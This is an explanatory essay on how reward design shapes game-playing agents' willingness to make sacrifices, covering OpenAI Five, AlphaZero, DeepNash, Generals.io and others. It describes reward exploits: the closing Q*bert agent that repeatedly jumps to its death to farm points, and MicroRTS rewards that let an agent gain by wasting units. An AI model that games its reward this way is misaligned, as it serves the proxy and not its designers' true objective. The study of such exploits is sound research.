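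H = T/(1 − γ)

Here T is the 0.133 seconds between actions. A horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993. With a horizon of H seconds, a reward *t* seconds away shrinks to roughly e^(−t/H) of its value. OpenAI Five's horizon grew from 60 to 840 seconds during training. The table gives the rise in the chance of winning that would make up for the penalty for a hero's death if the game ends at minute 35.

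| Time of death | Horizon 180 seconds | Horizon 360 seconds | Horizon 840 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 10 | No rise is enough | No rise is enough | 36 points |
| Minute 20 | No rise is enough | 44 points | 11 points |
| Minute 30 | 11 points | 5 points | 3 points |

With the shorter horizons, the win is too far away for its reward to justify an early death, but the other rewards can justify one. A hero that dies to bring down an outer tower loses 1 and gains 2.25 almost immediately, and its four teammates gain 2.25 each. The developers knew that destroying towers helps to win games, and by rewarding it they let the agent learn such sacrifices without looking 25 minutes ahead. The list has no such reward for a death that gains only time or information.

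The real thresholds are probably somewhat higher, because a death also gives the enemy gold and experience, and the subtraction counts these against the hero's team.

### Longer horizons, better results

To test the effect of the horizon, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent trained with a horizon of 180 seconds and continued its training with several different horizons. Agents with longer horizons beat the original more often, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. The improvements became smaller towards the end of that range.

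This is what we would expect from the table above if good play in Dota 2 involves slow returns. But a longer horizon helps with any slow plan, and the experiment did not separate plans that involve sacrifices from those that don't. The last increase, which took OpenAI Five's horizon to 840 seconds, also turned out to be unnecessary. The developers trained a second agent, Rerun, on the final version of the program and stopped at a horizon of 360 seconds. Rerun won over 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five.

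These horizons were unusually long at the time. OpenAI (2018), describing an earlier version, reports raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the time it takes a reward to lose half its value from 46 seconds to five minutes. The longest such time in the paper that introduced PPO was half a second.

### How OpenAI Five played

Early in training, OpenAI Five preferred large team fights to gathering resources, even though its reward function penalized dying. It won quickly if it got ahead but could not recover if it fell behind. Later it learned to avoid fights and collect resources when it was losing.

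Berner and colleagues also write that human players are often cautious when their hero has little health left, whereas OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was worth the risk. The reward discouraged attacks by weakened heroes more than any others. Before the adjustment for game time, a hero with a fifth of its health left that died attacking lost 0.79 for the health and 1 for the death. The comment about OpenAI Five's judgement is an impression from watching games. Berner and colleagues do not count the attacks or say how many succeeded, and they warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously.

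OpenAI's 2018 account describes a sacrifice of territory. Three paths, called lanes, connect the two bases, and each team has one lane where it can collect gold more safely. OpenAI Five repeatedly gave up its own safe lane to take control of the enemy's, which moved the fighting to the side that was harder for the enemy to defend. Professional teams had adopted this tactic only in the previous few years. The commentator Blitz said he learned it from a professional team after eight years of playing.

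OpenAI also observed that controlling the map often means giving up gold, because a team that gathers to attack towers has less time to collect it. The agent made this trade much as professionals did, which OpenAI took as a sign that it was planning far ahead. But an outer tower is worth a reward of 2.25 to each hero, as much as 375 gold, so an agent that looked only a few minutes ahead would often choose the tower too. Giving up the gold was still a strategic sacrifice if it raised the chance of winning, as the professionals' preference suggests it did, but the developers had already rewarded the agent directly for the towers it gained in return.

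In two cases, the agents settled for the immediate reward or avoided a danger for too long. In one, all five heroes at one stage stayed together in a single lane and fought whoever came. This earned more reward in the short run but less in the long run, because they lost the other lanes' resources. In response, the developers randomly assigned heroes to lanes in training and penalised them for leaving. A later test suggested that this had made little difference.

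The other case was Roshan, a powerful creature that belongs to neither team and stays in one place. Agents early in training had no chance against it, so they would have learned to avoid it before they were strong enough to fight it, much as the agents in Invest gave up on the bankers. The developers varied Roshan's health at random between zero and its full value, so that even a weak team could sometimes kill it and learn what that was worth.

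Berner and colleagues did not train a version that lacked only the penalty for dying, so none of this shows what effect that penalty had. In their one test of the reward as a whole, they removed all the intermediate rewards together.

Two accidents suggest that the agent's strength did not depend on the exact rewards. The program that beat amateur teams in 2018 had a bug that heavily penalized a hero for reaching level 25, which is an achievement. While fixing another problem, a developer found that setting 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero made it win about 55 per cent of its games against the unchanged version. Experts had designed the detailed reward to help the agent win, but the total reward stayed about the same after this change, which probably explains why training had not produced the improvement.

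### Dying for a teammate

A hero that dies so that its teammates can profit has a problem if each hero collects only its own rewards. OpenAI's developers dealt with this through a setting they called *team spirit*, written τ (tau), which mixes a hero's own reward ρ with the average ρ̄ of all five:

hero's final reward = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five share equally. Suppose one hero loses 1 and its four teammates gain 0.5 each. The team gains 1 in total, an average of 0.2 per hero. The hero that made the sacrifice receives

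−(1 − τ) + 0.2τ = −1 + 1.2τ

which is positive only if τ is above about 0.83. OpenAI Five's team spirit rose from 0.3 to 1 during training. At the start, the hero would have received −0.64 for this sacrifice, and at the end +0.2.

Rerun stopped at τ = 0.8, where the hero still gets −0.04 from the sacrifice and should refuse it. Rerun still beat OpenAI Five almost every time, so missing sacrifices this finely balanced cannot have hurt it much. The choice of τ also has a limited effect, because every hero gets the rewards for winning and for destroying buildings whatever τ is. It matters when teammates gain rewards of their own, such as gold or saved health.

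Full team spirit also spreads the penalty for dying. The hero that dies loses 0.2 instead of 1, and each teammate also loses 0.2. The thresholds in the table above fall to a fifth of their values. With a horizon of 840 seconds, a death at minute 10 has to raise the chance of winning by about 7 percentage points instead of 36 to offset the penalty.

The developers started with less than full sharing because full sharing makes credit assignment harder. A hero that receives a fifth of everything its teammates earn gets a lot of reward unrelated to its own actions. In tests early in training, agents with a team spirit of 0 improved fastest at first, but agents with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. Berner and colleagues expected a setting of 1 to work best later in training, but these tests covered only the early stage.

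Rerun had a related problem with the Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. The agents got worse when they began to use it and improved again after the developers banned it. OpenAI Five had received the item only after its team spirit reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that in Rerun, when such a valuable item changed hands, rewards became too erratic for the agents to predict.

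OpenAI Five also played alongside people, although it had trained only with copies of itself. Sheever, a Dota commentator who played in one of these games, said that her AI teammate Viper "gave his life for me at some point" (OpenAI, 2019). She added that it had trusted her to know what she was doing, and that she hadn't known. The agent may well have sacrificed itself for a teammate, but by her account this death might have achieved nothing.

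### When neither side wants to fight

In another project, extra penalties seem to have stopped agents from fighting. In *MiniHedgemony*, Wang and Soatto trained agents on a simplified version of Hedgemony, a defence-planning war game from the research organisation RAND. An attacker and a defender divide limited resources over 20 turns and choose their moves simultaneously.

Wang and Soatto first rewarded the agents by the game's own scoring rules. Over about 50 generations of self-play, later versions consistently beat earlier ones. The attacker's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, rose from below 300 to nearly 1,600, and the defender's rose from about 1,000 to nearly 2,000. The researchers then tried a *loss-averse* reward, which penalised bad outcomes more heavily, and an *action-cost* reward, which discouraged resource-intensive or unnecessary actions. Under these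 rewards the agents explored less, and many games ran out of time. In several runs, both sides learned to protect their scores and avoid a decisive fight.

Loss aversion can have this effect because it makes the average result of an even fight negative. Suppose two sides are equally strong, and the winner of a fight takes 10 points from the loser. If both count their losses one and a half times, the winner gets +10 and the loser −15, an average of −2.5. Staying at home gives 0, so both sides stay at home. Losses were also overweighted in the Marine's duel, but here the overweighting affects both players.

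Subtracting the opponent's reward, as OpenAI did, removes the problem. The winner then gets 10 + 15 = 25 and the loser gets −25, so each of two equal sides averages 0. OpenAI gives a related reason for the subtraction, to prevent the teams from finding situations where both gain.

Wang and Soatto suggest that Hedgemony's rules already reward caution, so an extra penalty counts the same risk twice. They chose penalties that were not potential-based and expected them to change the best play. The result fits that expectation, but it is weak evidence. MiniHedgemony was a student project for a Stanford course. Wang and Soatto had decided to compare playing styles only between agents whose later versions reliably beat earlier ones, and the agents with the extra penalties never met that condition. Training was also fragile, and one earlier setup collapsed until they limited how quickly the policy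 could change. It is unclear whether the agents were passive because that was the best response to the new rewards or because training had failed.

### The price of a punch

Fighting games offer a simpler example because most of the reward depends on a single weight. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models*, a doctoral thesis at Princeton, describes FightLadder, a set of tools for training agents on five fighting games, including Street Fighter II and Mortal Kombat. Apart from an overall scaling factor, the reward at each step is

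λ × (health the opponent loses) − (health the agent loses) + bonus

where the bonus comes only at the end of the game. Ding uses λ (lambda) to control how aggressive the agent is. In Street Fighter II, Fatal Fury 2 and Mortal Kombat it is 3, so an agent profits from losing up to 3 points of health for every point of damage it deals. In Street Fighter III and The King of Fighters '97 it is 1. Ding says that these values worked well in practice.

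The weight λ also determines whether two agents trained against each other both gain from fighting. If each hits the other for 10, both receive +20 when λ is 3 and 0 when λ is 1. When λ is 0.5, both receive −5 and would do better to avoid each other, like the loss-averse players in MiniHedgemony. A λ above 1 therefore discourages passive play but risks teaching both agents to keep trading hits.

Ding claims that a policy that beats another always has a higher expected reward under this scheme. This is correct for a single round. Suppose both fighters start with 100 health and cannot heal. Ignoring the bonus, their rewards differ by λ + 1 times the difference in the damage they dealt. The winner has more health left, so it has dealt more damage and gets the higher reward at any positive λ.

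Over many rounds the claim can fail. Suppose fighter A wins 60 rounds out of 100, each time with only 5 health left, and loses the other 40 without landing a blow. A deals an average of 60 damage per round and takes 97. With λ at 1, its average reward is −37 and its opponent's is +37, although A wins more often. The bonus doesn't necessarily correct this, because it grows with the winner's remaining health and is therefore larger for the opponent's one-sided wins. To put A ahead, the bonus would need to include a fixed amount of more than 185 points for winning, with an equal deduction for losing. With λ at 3, the fixed amount would have to exceed 370.

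An agent in training also has to choose between styles of play. A cautious style might win 90 rounds in 100 without taking damage and narrowly lose the other 10, dealing 95 damage in each. A riskier style might accept heavy damage to land the decisive blow and win every round with 5 health left. Without the bonus and with λ at 1, the cautious style averages 89.5 per round and the riskier one averages 5. Raising λ to 3 doesn't change the order, because both styles deal close to the full 100 damage per round. A larger weight on damage dealt makes an agent more willing to trade blows, but the reward still doesn't depend directly on winning.

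These examples are invented, and how often real fighters differ in this way is unknown. The reward was useful in practice. Ding reports that agents rewarded only for winning or losing did not learn to play well. With the detailed reward, an agent learned to beat nearly every computer-controlled character in Street Fighter and completed the whole game in more than 60 per cent of attempts.

Agents trained against each other were less reliable. When Ding froze the best of them and trained a new opponent to beat each one, the new opponent won between 88 and 100 per cent of the time on average. People could also beat them fairly consistently by playing defensively and timing low kicks well. These weaknesses may have nothing to do with how the reward weighs damage, since Ding compared training methods, not rewards.

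### No charge for lost units

A designer can also leave losses out. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, trained agents for MicroRTS with these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning | +10 |
| Losing | −10 |
| Producing a combat unit | +4 |
| Producing a worker | +1 |
| Harvesting one resource | +1 |
| Starting a valid attack | +1 |
| Constructing a building | +0.2 |

An agent loses no reward directly when a unit dies, so it can send workers to their deaths whenever that helps it win. It loses reward only if it does worse later without them. The best agent usually kept two workers harvesting, destroyed the enemy base with a carefully executed worker rush, and then produced combat units for the rest of the game. After about 60 hours of training on a single computer, it won on one map against every competition program that Huang and colleagues tested.

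Under this reward, a player who loses a combat unit and builds another earns 4 points again, so the agent can gain reward by wasting units as long as it has the resources to replace them. A potential based on living units would prevent this. Starting ten attacks also earns as much as winning, which gives the agent a reason to prolong a game it could finish. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can collect more reward through other good behaviour than by winning outright. They avoided a much larger reward for winning because, in their experience, very large rewards can make learning worse.

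The MicroRTS agent played well without a penalty for losing units. The researchers didn't also train it with such a penalty, so we can't tell whether it would have made fewer sacrifices or only wasted fewer units.

### What penalties are good for

Designers penalise damage mainly to give an agent earlier feedback, as with lost pieces in chess. *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an early example, an agent for a first-person shooter. The agent's score depended on kills, which were so rare at first that it had almost nothing to learn from. The designers therefore added small rewards for picking up health, weapons and ammunition, and small penalties for losing health or firing a shot.

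The need is greater in many of the Atari games that researchers use as tests. Most of them award points for success and nothing for failure, so an agent that loses a life gets a reward of 0, the same as when nothing happens. *Self Punishment and Reward Backfill for Deep Q-Learning* (2020) argues that the agent therefore cannot distinguish a bad state from a neutral one. It proposes *self-punishment*, in which the agent gives itself a negative reward when it loses a life.

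Other researchers get a similar effect by treating each lost life in training as the end of the game. The agent then learns to predict no further points after losing a life. Since nearly all rewards in these games are positive, it learns to avoid losing lives. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017) compared training with and without this rule. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the agent's average score rose much faster with the rule. The paper calls it reasonable to give the agent this extra information, since it is hard to imagine a situation in these games where losing a life would be the best play.

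That is probably true of Breakout, where a player who drops the ball gains nothing. But the rule would be harmful in a game where losing a life made later gains possible, because the agent counts only the points it earns before losing its current life. Suppose a player has three lives and expects to score 200 points with each, for a total of 600. A jump that earns 150 points but loses the first life right away leads to a total of 150 + 400 = 550, so playing on safely is better. If the jump earns 250, the total is 650 and jumping is better. The agent chooses correctly in both cases by comparing the jump's points with 200. But if the jump earns 150 and also opens a shortcut that doubles the value of the remaining two lives, jumping leads to a total of 950. The agent still compares 150 with 200 and doesn't jump.

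A fixed penalty for each lost life may do little harm if every game continues until the player has lost all five lives. The penalties then add up to the same total however the agent plays, much as the added rewards cancel in potential-based shaping. With discounting, they only give the agent a reason to lose its lives later. In Dota 2, however, heroes return after dying, and a player may die twice or fifteen times in a game, so the total penalty depends on how the agent plays.

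The speed advantage may also shrink as training continues. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this in Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players move armies across a grid to capture the opponent's general. The previous best agent had trained with potential-based shaping. Its designers reported that self-play without shaping led to an overly aggressive style that opponents could exploit, and the agent with shaping won 71.9 per cent of its games against the one without.

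The 2026 study compared four training runs with shaping and four without. After 24 hours, the runs with shaping led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70 per cent of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 per cent, and the best run without shaping was stronger than two of the four with it. The study's final agent trained without shaping on roughly ten times as much play as these runs and reached superhuman strength.

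## Does an agent rewarded only for winning learn to sacrifice?

An agent rewarded only for winning can learn to sacrifice, at least in chess. AlphaZero learns only from the results of its games, and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik saw it make long-term sacrifices of material early in its training. For most other agents that learn this way, researchers have measured win rates but have not counted sacrifices. Learning from results alone also takes a lot of practice.

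Older chess programs counted material instead. They could sacrifice too, but only if they could calculate the gain.

### Counting material

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the American mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described how a computer could choose a move by giving each position a score. He offered this formula as an example:

score = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops + knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × legal moves

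Each term stands for White's number minus Black's. The king's value of 200 represents checkmate. A player's other pieces are worth 39 points in total at the start of the game, so no amount of material can outweigh a win. This avoids the problem of the chess agent described earlier, which received 10 for winning and lost 14 for the pieces it gave up.

The program searches a fixed number of moves ahead, assuming that the opponent always chooses the reply that is worst for the program. It then picks the move that leads to the best outcome, rather than the one with the best immediate score. Shannon estimated that searching three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions. At a millionth of a second per position, that takes more than 16 minutes for one move.

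In the clearance sacrifice, White gives up a rook, then a queen, and gives checkmate on the third move. If the program looks only two moves ahead for each side, it stops just before the checkmate. The best it can find after giving up the rook is to lose nothing more, which scores about −5, so it prefers any move that keeps the material level. If it looks one move further and recognises checkmate, it plays the sacrifice. Shannon expected such a program to sacrifice a queen readily whenever the gain fell within its computing limits.

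A fixed search depth has an effect similar to a low discount factor, because the program gives full weight to outcomes within that depth and none to later ones.

### The horizon effect

Stopping at a fixed depth can also make a program give up pieces for nothing. Suppose Black has trapped White's bishop and will capture it two moves from now. White can push a pawn that attacks Black's queen, and Black then has to use a move to capture the pawn. This delays the loss of the bishop to just past the program's search depth, so the program counts a loss of 1 point instead of 3 and gives up the pawn. On the next turn it faces the same choice and may give up another pawn, but it still loses the bishop eventually.

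Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion in correspondence chess, described this behaviour in 1973 and called it the *horizon effect*. The horizon is the depth of the search and is unrelated to discounting. Giving up the pawns doesn't improve White's chance of winning, so it is a blunder, though it might look like a sacrifice to someone watching.

The score can also be badly wrong if the search stops in the middle of an exchange. If White's last move in the search takes Black's queen, White appears to be 9 points ahead, even if Black can take White's queen in reply. Shannon therefore proposed scoring only *quiescent* positions, in which no important capture is pending. His program would keep searching until it reached one, up to about ten moves. *The Historical Development of Computer Chess and Its Impact on Artificial Intelligence* reports that most chess programs came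 to do this. Some programmers call quiescent positions "Turing dead", after Alan Turing, who also argued for scoring only these.

This extra search, now called *quiescence search*, helps with sacrifices that lead to a quick series of forced moves. In the clearance sacrifice, a program that follows only captures beyond its normal depth misses the final knight move, which captures nothing, but a program that also follows checks finds it. Shannon proposed saving time by ignoring unpromising moves, but he warned against discarding a move just because it leaves a piece where the opponent can take it, since such moves are often strong.

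Quiescence search helps little with a sacrifice whose benefits come slowly. When Spielmann gave up his queen for a knight and a bishop, he was 3 points behind, and he stayed behind for many moves. Shannon's formula gives 0.1 points for each extra legal move, so Spielmann would have needed more than 30 extra legal moves to outweigh the loss, and a typical position has only about 30 in total. For a gambit that gives up one pawn, more than ten would be enough.

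A programmer can make the program more likely to sacrifice by raising the weight on legal moves, but then has to work out how much each advantage is worth. Shannon suggested that a second program might adjust the weights based on which games the first one won. He added that none of the methods proposed by then seemed very practical.

### How AlphaZero finds a costly move

AlphaZero learns to score positions entirely from game results. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero receives no penalty for losing a piece.

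Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have led to good estimates and moves that have a high probability from the network but that the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the result, and the search uses this to update the average estimate for every move that led there. During training, AlphaZero does this 800 times per move.

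Suppose AlphaZero's search visits a sacrifice 100 times. The first 10 visits average −0.5, and then the search finds a forced checkmate. If the next 90 visits all lead to it and score +1, the average rises to 0.85. AlphaZero will then prefer the sacrifice to a safe move with an average of 0.2, although it has never played the sacrifice in a real game.

Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves that the search visited most, and its estimated result towards the real result of the game. The next time a similar position comes up, the network gives the sacrifice a higher probability, so the search tries it sooner and has more visits left for what follows. AlphaZero can practise the follow-up in its search, which is how it deals with the beginner's problem of having to make a sacrifice many times before learning how to follow it up.

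An untrained network can't do this well. With about 30 possible moves in each position, there are about 24 million sequences of five moves, counting both players' moves, and 800 visits cover almost none of them. The search gets deeper as the network learns to ignore most moves. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) measured how the network's preferences for White's first move narrowed during training. At the start, the network gave all 20 legal moves about the same probability. After a million training steps of 4,096 positions each, its preferences were as narrow as an even choice among seven or eight moves.

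A narrow search can also miss a sacrifice. If the network gives the sacrifice a probability close to zero, the search may never visit it often enough to find the gain. AlphaZero's developers added random noise during training so that the search would sometimes try moves to which the network gave low probabilities.

### AlphaZero still learned to count pieces

An agent that gets no reward for material still has good reason to learn what pieces are worth, because the player with more of them usually wins. McGrath and colleagues tested whether AlphaZero had learned this. For 100,000 positions, they predicted the network's estimate of the result using only the difference between the two players in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights that gave the best predictions showed how much each piece mattered to the estimate. After about 128,000 training steps, these weights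 were close to the values that human players use.

*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) reached a similar result from the outcomes of games AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. With a pawn worth 1, a knight was worth 3.05, a bishop 3.33, a rook 5.63 and a queen 9.5.

These values are averages over many positions, and AlphaZero does not have to follow them in any particular position. If giving up the queen leads to checkmate, its reward does not penalize the move.

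To see when AlphaZero learned about other advantages, McGrath and colleagues also predicted its estimates from six scores calculated by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. These included material, king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Material began to matter at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000 or later. A sacrifice with no immediate return often gains advantages like these last three, so a player needs to take them into account to judge it.

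The network also seems to have learned a partial substitute for quiescence search. McGrath and colleagues tried to predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the activity inside AlphaZero's network, and examined the positions with the largest errors. In 12 of these, the prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish doesn't need to score such positions accurately, because its quiescence search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop partway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the capture.

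These tests show only that certain information is present in the network or correlates with its estimates. McGrath and colleagues point out that the tests don't establish what causes AlphaZero to choose a move.

### Kramnik's 300 games

The most direct evidence about sacrifices comes from Kramnik, a co-author of the study by McGrath and colleagues. They had versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training play each other, and gave him a random sample of 100 games from each of three pairings. He described how the versions' play differed before seeing the study's other results.

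| Training steps | What Kramnik saw |
|---|---|
| 16,000 against 32,000 | The earlier version misjudged material in complex positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges |
| 32,000 against 64,000 | The earlier version sometimes underestimated the later one's attacks and long-term material sacrifices |
| 64,000 against 128,000 | The later version sometimes accepted the earlier one's sacrifices, defended well and won with the extra material |

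By step 64,000, about 6 per cent of the way through its training, AlphaZero was sacrificing material for long-term gains, even though it had first learned to value material.

Some of AlphaZero's early sacrifices were unsound. An attack that worked against the version trained for 32,000 steps could fail against the version trained for 128,000 steps, which was better at judging which attacks would succeed. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, so an attack it can't yet defend against will seem better than it is until more training improves its defence.

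This evidence is one expert's impression of 300 games. The study doesn't report how many sacrifices there were, how often they led to wins, or whether a version trained with a penalty for lost pieces would have made fewer.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, give an example of AlphaZero passing up a capture. In one position, most chess players would take on h5 with a rook and continue their attack on that side of the board. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side. They describe this as the only plan that kept its advantage. Under the definition used earlier, declining a capture is a sacrifice if the capture would have won material, so this may not have been a sacrifice if Black could have taken the rook or won the material back.

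The researchers wanted to find ideas in AlphaZero's play that people could learn. Four top grandmasters got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples like this one, which suggests that its unusual moves follow patterns people can understand. However, the researchers weren't testing sacrifices in particular.

### Pieces and secrets in Stratego

In the board game Stratego, a player may have to choose between capturing a piece and keeping the rank of their own piece hidden. Each player has 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players can see where the enemy pieces are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players see the ranks of both pieces and the weaker one leaves the board, so a player who captures a piece also reveals the rank of the piece that captured it.

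*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program trained entirely through self-play. The training method temporarily adjusts the reward to keep the policy close to an earlier one, which helps it settle on an equilibrium, but this adjustment doesn't count pieces. Unlike AlphaZero, DeepNash doesn't search ahead during a game. It won 42 of 50 ranked games against strong human players on the Gravon website, which put it third in the rankings.

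In one of those games, DeepNash could have used its 9, the second-highest rank, to capture an enemy 6. Its policy gave positive probabilities to three moves, none of which was the capture. Perolat and colleagues think it was probably protecting the identity of its 9. If so, this was a strategic sacrifice, because DeepNash gave up a sure material gain to hide information that was worth more.

In another game, DeepNash was behind by a 7 and an 8. But it knew where the opponent's 10, 9, one 8 and two 7s were, while the opponent had not identified any of DeepNash's remaining pieces. DeepNash estimated the value of its position at 0.403 on a scale from −1 to +1. If we ignore draws, this corresponds to a chance of winning of

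(1 + 0.403) / 2 ≈ 70%

and it did go on to win. People sometimes describe this as DeepNash trading two pieces for information. Perolat and colleagues write only that it had lost them, and the position alone can't tell us whether it gave them up on purpose. The example does show that an agent trained without a count of pieces can consider itself ahead when it has fewer of them.

Hunting for material sometimes works, even against DeepNash. Another program, Celsius1.1, often attacked early with a high-ranking piece to capture as much as it could. DeepNash won 97.9 per cent of their 800 games, but Perolat and colleagues report that it lost most of the other 17 or so to this strategy.

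### AlphaGo's narrow wins

In Go, players score points for the territory they control, and a win by half a point counts as much as a win by 50. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the leading professional Lee Sedol in 2016, chose moves to maximise its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. When it was ahead, it often played safe moves that gave up points. In 2017 it won the first game of its match against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player in the world, by half a point.

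An invented example shows why this makes sense. Suppose AlphaGo is ahead and has two options:

| Move | Wins | Losses | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 98 in 100, by 1.5 points | 2 in 100, by 10.5 points | +1.3 |
| Ambitious | 90 in 100, by 20.5 points | 10 in 100, by 10.5 points | +17.4 |

The safe move is a strategic sacrifice because it gives up an average of 16 points to lose 8 fewer games in 100. An agent rewarded for winning chooses it, whereas an agent rewarded for its margin would choose the ambitious move.

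A reward only for winning penalizes neither good sacrifices nor harmless waste, so not every point the agent gives up is a sacrifice. If two moves are both certain to win, the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the one that scores more, so it may give up points for nothing. The same applies to pieces in chess.

### Aggression in Generals.io

The best evidence on what shaping adds to a reward for winning comes from the game Generals.io. One of the most important decisions in the game is whether to give up 40 to 50 soldiers to take a neutral castle, which then produces one soldier every other turn.

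A castle that takes 45 soldiers to capture therefore needs 90 turns to replace them. Self-play games between copies of the strongest agent last about 730 turns, so a castle captured at turn 200 would produce a net gain of about 220 soldiers by the end. Until turn 290, however, its owner has fewer soldiers than if they hadn't captured it, and an opponent who attacks during that time may win.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, trained an agent to copy moves from 16,320 games involving highly rated human players, then improved it through self-play with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. This produced the overly aggressive agent mentioned earlier, which experienced players could beat by defending well. The version with shaping used a potential based on how much land and how many soldiers and castles each player had. It beat the agent without shaping in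 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games.

The agent rewarded only for winning took too many risks, which is the opposite of the problem that penalties for losses create. In theory, shaping doesn't change which play is best, so the difference must come from how the agents learned. One likely explanation is that the unshaped agent trained against opponents that also defended badly, much as AlphaZero's early attacks worked until its defence improved. The shaped agent's advantage was smaller when each agent played the original copying agent, which the shaped agent beat in 73.6 per cent of games and the unshaped agent in 68.8 per cent. The shaped agents also made mistakes about investment. In one recorded game, Straka and Schmid's final agent kept capturing castles while under attack.

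*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 study by Straka, Schmid and a third researcher, shows that the reward did not have to produce the excessive aggression. Its agent started from random play, copied no human games and received only +1 or −1 at the end of each game, with no discounting. Over two months it came first in all ten weekly rankings on the public website and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. It also won 22 of 23 games against the shaped agent from 2025, losing the other only because its connection failed. We can't conclude from that comparison which reward is better, because the new agent also had a different network and much more training.

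The four runs with shaping and four without, mentioned earlier, are a fairer test because they differed only in the reward. The shaped runs were slightly behind on average for the first 1,500 rounds of training, then pulled ahead. After 24 hours, or about 5,000 rounds, they won 75 per cent of direct games against the unshaped runs. After 48 hours, this had fallen to 65 per cent, an average lead of about 90 Elo points, but the lead varied widely between runs. When the researchers paired runs that had started from the same random seed, two pairs were almost level, and in the other two the shaped run was still ahead by 152 and 219 points. With only four pairs, it is hard to say how quickly the advantage shrinks or whether it would disappear completely.

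The potential in this test left out castles and counted only soldiers and land. Capturing a castle therefore lowered the agent's reward at first. Suppose both players have 200 soldiers and 50 squares, and one of them uses 45 soldiers to take a castle. The change in potential is

0.3 × ln(155/200) / ln(1.6) + 0.3 × ln(51/50) / ln(1.3) ≈ −0.14

The agent immediately loses 0.14 for a sacrifice, when a whole game is worth only 1. It gets this back later because the shaping rewards cancel out over the whole game. The shaped runs were stronger on average, even though the reward initially counted a useful sacrifice as a loss.

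The study compares the agents' playing strength but does not count the castles they capture, so it doesn't show whether shaping made them more or less willing to sacrifice. An agent could become stronger by attacking at better times, defending more carefully or making fewer simple mistakes, without getting any better at sacrifices.

### The cost of one number per game

An agent rewarded only for winning learns very little from each game. If a sacrifice raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, the agent would need to play about 800 games with the sacrifice and 800 without it to distinguish the improvement from luck with reasonable confidence. For an improvement from 50 to 51 per cent, it would need about 20,000 of each. A penalty for losing the piece gives the agent a clear signal after one move, but that signal wrongly discourages the sacrifice.

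In practice, an agent doesn't need so many games for every position, because a neural network can apply what it learns in one position to similar ones. AlphaZero's search also gives it information about many moves it never plays.

An agent that starts with random moves may have a more basic difficulty. In a full-size game of Generals.io, it hardly ever captures the enemy general, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The 2026 study solved this by starting the generals only 2 to 6 squares apart and increasing the distance over five stages to between 17 and 28. The agent moved to the next stage when it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against an opponent that moved at random. The shaped runs in the comparison used the same stages, so the comparison doesn't show how an agent without shaping would do if it started on the full-size game.

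Rewarding an agent only for winning is not always practical. In Ding's fighting games, agents rewarded only for the result did not learn to play well, though they might have with longer training or easier opponents.

Longer training can take a lot of computing, though. The final Generals.io agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, a total of 672 processor-hours. The best agent from 2025, which copied human games and used a shaped reward, needed 36 hours of self-play on one processor to reach the top 25 players.

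## How can a sound sacrifice be told from a blunder or an exploit?

A sound sacrifice and a blunder can lower the proxy reward by the same amount, so the reward alone doesn't separate them. We also need to know whether the move helped the true objective. Comparing a move with the best alternative gives four cases:

| | Helps the true objective | Harms the true objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Proxy reward rises** | Ordinary good move | Reward exploit |
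| **Proxy reward falls** | Sound sacrifice | Blunder |

A move can change rows as the game goes on. The Marine that uses a Stimpack immediately loses 10 points but is 5 points ahead by the end of the duel. An agent that harms itself to exploit its reward also takes a loss and then more than makes up for it in points. If the reward recovers after a loss, the agent had an incentive to take that loss, but the designer has to measure the true objective separately to find out whether the loss was a good idea.

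### Deaths that earned points

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player completes a level by hopping around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes an agent that collected some points and then stopped working on the level. It waited until an enemy was right next to it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, and it kept repeating this.

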